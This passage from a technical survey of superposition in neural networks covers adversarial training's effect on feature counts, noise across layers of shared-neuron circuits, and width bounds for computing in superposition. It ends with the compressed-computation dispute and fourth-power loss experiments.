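| Largest single-layer networks (512 units or 64 filters) | More, even with ten classes |
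| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds protective features to a network with spare capacity and reduces the number of features in one already short of capacity. Some results don't fit this account. With three classes, weak attacks during training raised the number of effective features and stronger attacks lowered it, and some two-class networks had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

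The two ResNet-18 results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the robust ImageNet networks may have been short of capacity. The measures also differ. The effective-feature count rises when a network uses its features more evenly, even if it stores no new ones and their overlaps stay the same, so a higher count does not show that interference increased. A lower autoencoder error does not show that interference fell, either. Neither study measured the overlaps between features in an image network before and after adversarial training.

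The storage rule also covers a narrower case than these experiments, because it assumes a fixed list of features that the network must reconstruct. Under that assumption, an attack can only make an extra feature less worthwhile. A classifier has no such list, so it can learn new features that make its answer harder to change, for instance by detecting the same object in several ways. The benefit of such a feature can exceed the interference it adds.

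## Keeping noise down through several layers of computation

When a network computes new features from stored ones over several layers, noise that survives one layer enters the next. Computing also needs weights, which have to share space just as the features do. So although the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, the number it can compute grows only as about the square of the width.

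### Many small circuits in one network

Suppose a network has D neurons in each layer. It has to run T small circuits, each w neurons wide, but only z of them are active on any one input. An inactive circuit's activations should all be zero. If Tw is larger than D, the circuits have to share neurons. With D = 4,096, w = 4, T = 10,000 and z = 5, the circuits would need 40,000 neurons per layer to avoid sharing, almost ten times as many as the network has.

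The network shares its large neurons among the small circuits by copying each small neuron onto c large ones and reading its value back as their average. Neurons in the same circuit are often active together, so they get separate large neurons. Two neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron.

1. Divide the D neurons into w groups, one for each position in a circuit. Each small neuron then uses c of the D/w neurons in its group.
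2. Two small neurons in the same group share a large one with probability of about c²w/D, because each of the first neuron's c copies has a chance of cw/D of landing on one of the second's.
3. If they share one, the average picks up 1/c of the other neuron's value. The mean squared error from one active circuit is therefore (c²w/D) × (1/c²), which is w/D.
4. The z active circuits contribute unrelated errors, so the total is zw/D.

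The mean squared error is the usual k/d, with zw active features in D dimensions. In the example it is 0.005, so a typical error is 0.07. Making more copies doesn't change the typical error, but it limits the worst error to z/c, which occurs when a circuit shares a neuron with every active circuit.

The first layer has no other error, because the network can place the inputs anywhere. In the second layer, an inactive circuit reads about 0.07 instead of 0, and its weights still act on that value. If nothing stops it, the result leaks into every circuit that shares a neuron with it. Each leak multiplies the mean square by w/D, but T circuits leak at once, so the typical error grows by a factor of √(Tw/D) per layer. This factor is always above 1 when circuits share neurons. In the example it is 3.1, so the error grows from 0.07 to 0.22, 0.68 and then 2.1 by the fourth layer, about twice the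 size of a signal of 1.

Thresholds on the inactive circuits prevent this growth. They keep small disturbances from activating a circuit, so neurons that serve only inactive circuits stay at zero and pass nothing on. Errors can then spread only through neurons that an active circuit is using, and the error in inactive circuits stays at about 0.07 in every layer.

Active circuits can't block noise in the same way, because a neuron that lets the signal through lets noise through too. Each of the T inactive circuits leaks a mean squared error of (w/D) × (zw/D) into an active one, so from the second layer on, each layer adds an error of about

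√(zTw²/D²)

This is 0.22 in the example. Errors from successive layers add like independent noise, so their total grows with the square root of depth and reaches about 0.65 by layer 10.

This is an order-of-magnitude calculation, not a theorem. It assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated and that the network reshuffles which circuits share neurons at each layer. Without the reshuffling, the same circuits would interfere with each other at every layer. It also assumes that every circuit tolerates small disturbances when inactive, which requires something like a negative bias. Pairs of neurons that form a clipped step could filter noise even while active.

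### Interference weights

We can calculate the same error from the weights alone. Adding up the weights of all the circuits gives one D by D matrix. Ideally, this matrix would not connect a circuit in one layer to an unrelated circuit in the next, but it does because 10,000 other circuits have weights on the same neurons. These unwanted connections have a mean square of about Tw²/D², which in the example makes them about a tenth as strong as a real connection. Multiplying the mean square by z, the number of active circuits, gives the error in the previous formula.

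Olah, Turner and Conerly study this kind of noise in a 2025 note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. It is present in the weights whatever the input, unlike interference between active features, so it is a problem for anyone who tries to read a network's computation from its weights. The example has about 100 million pairs of unrelated circuits and only 10,000 real connections between a circuit and itself in the next layer, so the strongest false connections could be hard to distinguish from real ones. Many of these false connections would have no effect on ordinary inputs because thresholds block them, so a list of large weights doesn't show which connections the network uses.

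### Why computing has a lower limit than storing

The error from inactive circuits is smaller than the signal only if T is below about D²/(zw²), or 210,000 circuits in the example. If the error must be small in every circuit on every input, the limit drops to about D²/(z²w²), or 42,000, and a logarithmic factor reduces it further.

For comparison, the earlier storage boundary of 8k ln m, for reading every feature correctly on nearly every input, allows about 130 billion features with 20 active features and 4,096 dimensions. That is enough for the values of 33 billion four-neuron circuits. Doubling the width squares the storage limit but only quadruples the computation limit.

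The difference arises because each circuit has w² weights per layer, and the network has only D² weights to represent them all. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a lower bound on width from this constraint by counting tasks. In the simplest task, a network takes m on/off features and outputs them in a different order.

1. There are m! possible orders. If the architecture is fixed, each order needs its own setting of the weights, because two networks with identical weights give identical outputs.
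2. Weights that take up B bits in total have 2ᴮ possible settings, so B must be at least log₂(m!), which is about m log₂ m for large m.
3. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of D by D matrices, D must grow at least as √(m log m).

For a million features, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that many bits fit in a single matrix with about 1,075 rows and columns, so the bound doesn't rule out reordering the running example's features in a layer of 4,096 neurons. However, the number of features can't grow exponentially with the layer's width, since D neurons can compute at most about D²/log D features.

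The same bound holds for lists of logical ANDs, where each output is 1 if two chosen inputs are both active. It applies to any activation function and still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. To allow for these errors, the proof uses a set of tasks whose correct outputs differ on many inputs, just as the codewords of an error-correcting code differ in many positions. The bound is for an architecture that can perform every task in a large family, so a particular task may need less.

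### Correction layers

Analyzing computation through several layers first requires a standard for how accurate each layer must be. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear reader must do more than separate inputs where a feature is present from those where it is absent. Two features can both be separable in this way even though no single layer of neurons can make their AND separable, because the gap between present and absent readings can be arbitrarily small. The paper therefore requires every reading to be within ε of the correct 0 or 1.

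The basic construction computes the AND of every pair of m features. One neuron per pair would take about m²/2 neurons, so each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features. It has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its features are. The readout for a pair averages the neurons whose subsets include both features. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons, but if few features are active, most of the neurons in the average have the correct value.

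The required width grows only as a power of log m. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound on width, which assumes square matrices throughout, because this layer's input matrix has a column for each of the m features and each pair of features has its own readout outside the layer. The power is also large, and Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. If the input features are in superposition, the width grows as about √m.

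Errors would grow if such layers ran one after another, so Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each computing layer. It takes in the on/off features and outputs the same features with less interference. Cleaning each feature separately with a clipped step would take two neurons per feature, so a correction layer has to clean many features with shared neurons.

Shi and colleagues describe the layer as a random code with weights of −1, 0 and 1, followed by a piecewise-linear rounding step. The code works because the features are on or off, so the correct total of any combination with these weights is a whole number. Rounding then removes the noise if it is small enough. Continuous features would not give whole-number totals to round to.

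A network with 2L layers can run a logical circuit L layers deep and m features wide by alternating the two kinds of layer. It needs a width of about m^(2/3)k² neurons if at most k features are active at any stage, so D neurons can handle about D^1.5/k³ features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 4,096 neurons can handle about 33,000 features when two are active, but less than one feature when 100 are active. The guarantee therefore does not cover the running example. It also allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. The main text only sketches the proofs, and Shi and colleagues describe the argument for deep circuits as a sketch with draft supporting material.

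Adler and Shavit get closer to the lower bound by removing the error completely after each step. The simplest version covers ANDs whose inputs no other output uses.

1. Each feature has a random set of neurons as its code. Averaging over the set gives about 1 if the feature is active and a value close to 0 if it isn't.
2. Each output also has a random set of neurons. The network sends both inputs of the AND to that set, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the neurons are on only if both inputs are active. Overlaps between sets add some weak false activity.
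3. Averaging over the output's set dilutes this false activity. The network then writes the result in a new random code.
4. A few more ReLUs with biases set every value below a half to exactly 0 and every value near 1 to exactly 1.

Because no error remains, the network can chain any number of these steps. The full method handles inputs that feed many outputs separately from the rest. It needs about √m log m neurons for m outputs, which is within a factor of √log m of the lower bound, but it allows only two active features at a time. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log m, and at k = 100 the factor 2ᵏ alone is about 10³⁰. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this exponential growth in width and the restriction to on/off features.

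| Task | How many fit, leaving out constants | Status and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Store features and read them once | e^(d/8k) features in d dimensions | Theorem for random directions and nearly every input |
| Run T circuits of width w | D²/(zw²) circuits | Order-of-magnitude estimate; needs circuits that tolerate noise when inactive |
| Run deep logical circuits with correction layers | D^1.5/k³ features per layer, up to logarithmic factors | Sketched proof; on/off features; rare failures allowed |
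| Compute ANDs with exact thresholding | D²/log²D outputs | Proved; at most two features active |
| Upper limit for computing ANDs or permutations | D²/log D outputs | Proved for families of tasks; fixed depth and precision |

### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Being able to read combinations of features from a trained network is weak evidence that it learned to compute them, because Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A probe that detects such a combination may be picking up something the model never uses.

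Some direct evidence comes from training. Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on ANDs and found that the learned weights contained the shared sets of neurons from the thresholding construction. Hänni and colleagues also cite an experiment in which small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 small barely affected its output, which they regard as weak evidence that the model corrects errors.

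In the most closely studied case, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Dedicating one neuron to each of 50 features and ignoring the other 50 gives a loss of 0.083 per feature, after dividing by the activation probability. The trained network had a lower loss, which seemed to show that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

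Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the gain to a side effect of the architecture. The inputs first passed through a fixed random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, given by a matrix E with one direction per feature. A residual connection then added the embedded inputs directly to the output. The whole network had to output ReLU(x) + x, but the residual path supplied EᵀEx instead of x. The neurons therefore had to produce

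ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The off-diagonal entries of M are the negated overlaps between the embedding directions. The task therefore required the neurons to cancel interference as well as compute ReLUs, and fitting part of this linear term lowered the loss.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the gain disappeared for sparse inputs. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss returned to 0.083. With random matrices in place of M, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, roughly the size of a typical overlap in 1,000 dimensions, and rose as they grew further. The trained neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions in which M was strongest.

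The mechanism is only partly clear. A hand-built solution calculated from M beat the 50-feature baseline but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, removing M is a direct test, and the result is hard to explain if the original gain came from computing extra ReLUs.

### Changing the exponent of the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection from the network, which again had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, each active with probability 0.02. Trained with squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and dropped the rest, but when the loss was the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers.

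They measured how unevenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The ratio varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds.

In the fourth-power network, each feature had its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was part of 10 to 12 combinations. A feature's weights to its own neurons averaged 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons were slightly negative, so the ReLU kept those neurons off. To check that the combination identifies the feature, the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the strongest output.

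They also rebuilt the network with only three adjustable numbers: one weight inside the combinations, one outside them and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Computing only half the features gave about 28 times the trained loss. Combinations chosen at random gave 1.7 to 1.9 times, and the best designed ones, with small and even overlaps, gave 1.12 times. The researchers don't fully understand the remaining differences in the weights.

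The result depends on the exponent because dropping a feature causes one large error whenever that feature is active, while sharing space causes small errors in many outputs. An error of 1 adds as much squared error as 100 errors of 0.1, but 100 times as much fourth-power error.

In the running example, the best linear readers only reduced the squared-error loss from 100 to 99.6. With fourth-power error, always outputting 0 still gives a loss of 100, but normal noise has a mean fourth power of 3σ⁴. If every tied linear reader has the same gain a, absent features add 1,788a⁴ to the loss and active ones add about 100(1 − a)⁴. The loss is lowest at a gain of 0.28, where it is about 38.

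Linear readers thus remove more than half of the loss without any change to the features, their importance or the width. The outputs are still too small, as were the trained network's. Shi and colleagues report that the trained network's outputs rose by only about 0.81 for each unit of input. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, since smaller outputs leak less into the many inactive features.

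The linear calculation is relevant because the trained network, unlike the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, has no ReLU after its readout. Its 50 ReLUs come before the final linear step, so they can't filter the outputs, which may be why squared error doesn't produce superposition here. Shi and colleagues also caution against concluding that computation always needs a higher exponent than storage, because the evidence covers one task and one architecture.

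The network also has only one computing layer, so the error that inactive circuits pass back from the second layer on never arises. The network supports the idea that training can make features share neurons, but it doesn't test whether training can control the noise through several layers. The match with the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues is loose, since their features are on or off and this network's inputs are continuous.

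### Fourth-power training at larger widths

Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with both losses and compared the resulting directions with untrained random ones. They used R, the mean squared noise of the best linear readers divided by the theoretical floor, as in their study of published dictionaries. They also calculated a "frontier", a worst-case limit on the number of active features. If the frontier is 4.5, a linear reader with a threshold can detect any feature when up to four are active, but with five active, at least one feature has no reliable reader.

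These are the results for networks with twice as many features as neurons:

| Neurons | R, squared error | R, fourth power | R, random | Frontier, squared error | Frontier, fourth power | Frontier, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.019 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.010 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.003 | 1.07 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

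Squared error leaves some features with very short directions, and signals from features with longer directions can be mistaken for them. The worst of these features becomes unreadable as soon as two features are active, however wide the network is. Fourth-power training avoids this and puts R almost exactly at the floor. But random directions also come close to the floor, so the frontier measures what training adds more clearly.

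By that measure the benefit is modest, and it may shrink in wider networks. The trained frontier is 1.42 times the random one at 50 neurons and 1.18 times at 400. The absolute advantage peaks at 1.8 active features at 200 neurons and falls to 1.6 at 400. Borobia and colleagues trained all the networks for 50,000 steps, so they can't tell whether the wider ones reached a limit or needed more training.

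To separate the effect of the directions from that of the readers, they also froze random directions and trained only the readers. The frontier stayed close to that of the untrained networks, so the improvement comes from moving the directions. The trained readers let through about 1.9 times as much squared noise as the best linear readers for the same directions, yet their training loss was more than four times lower. When the directions and readers trained together, the noise was within 3% of the best possible for those directions, and the advantage in training loss was larger.
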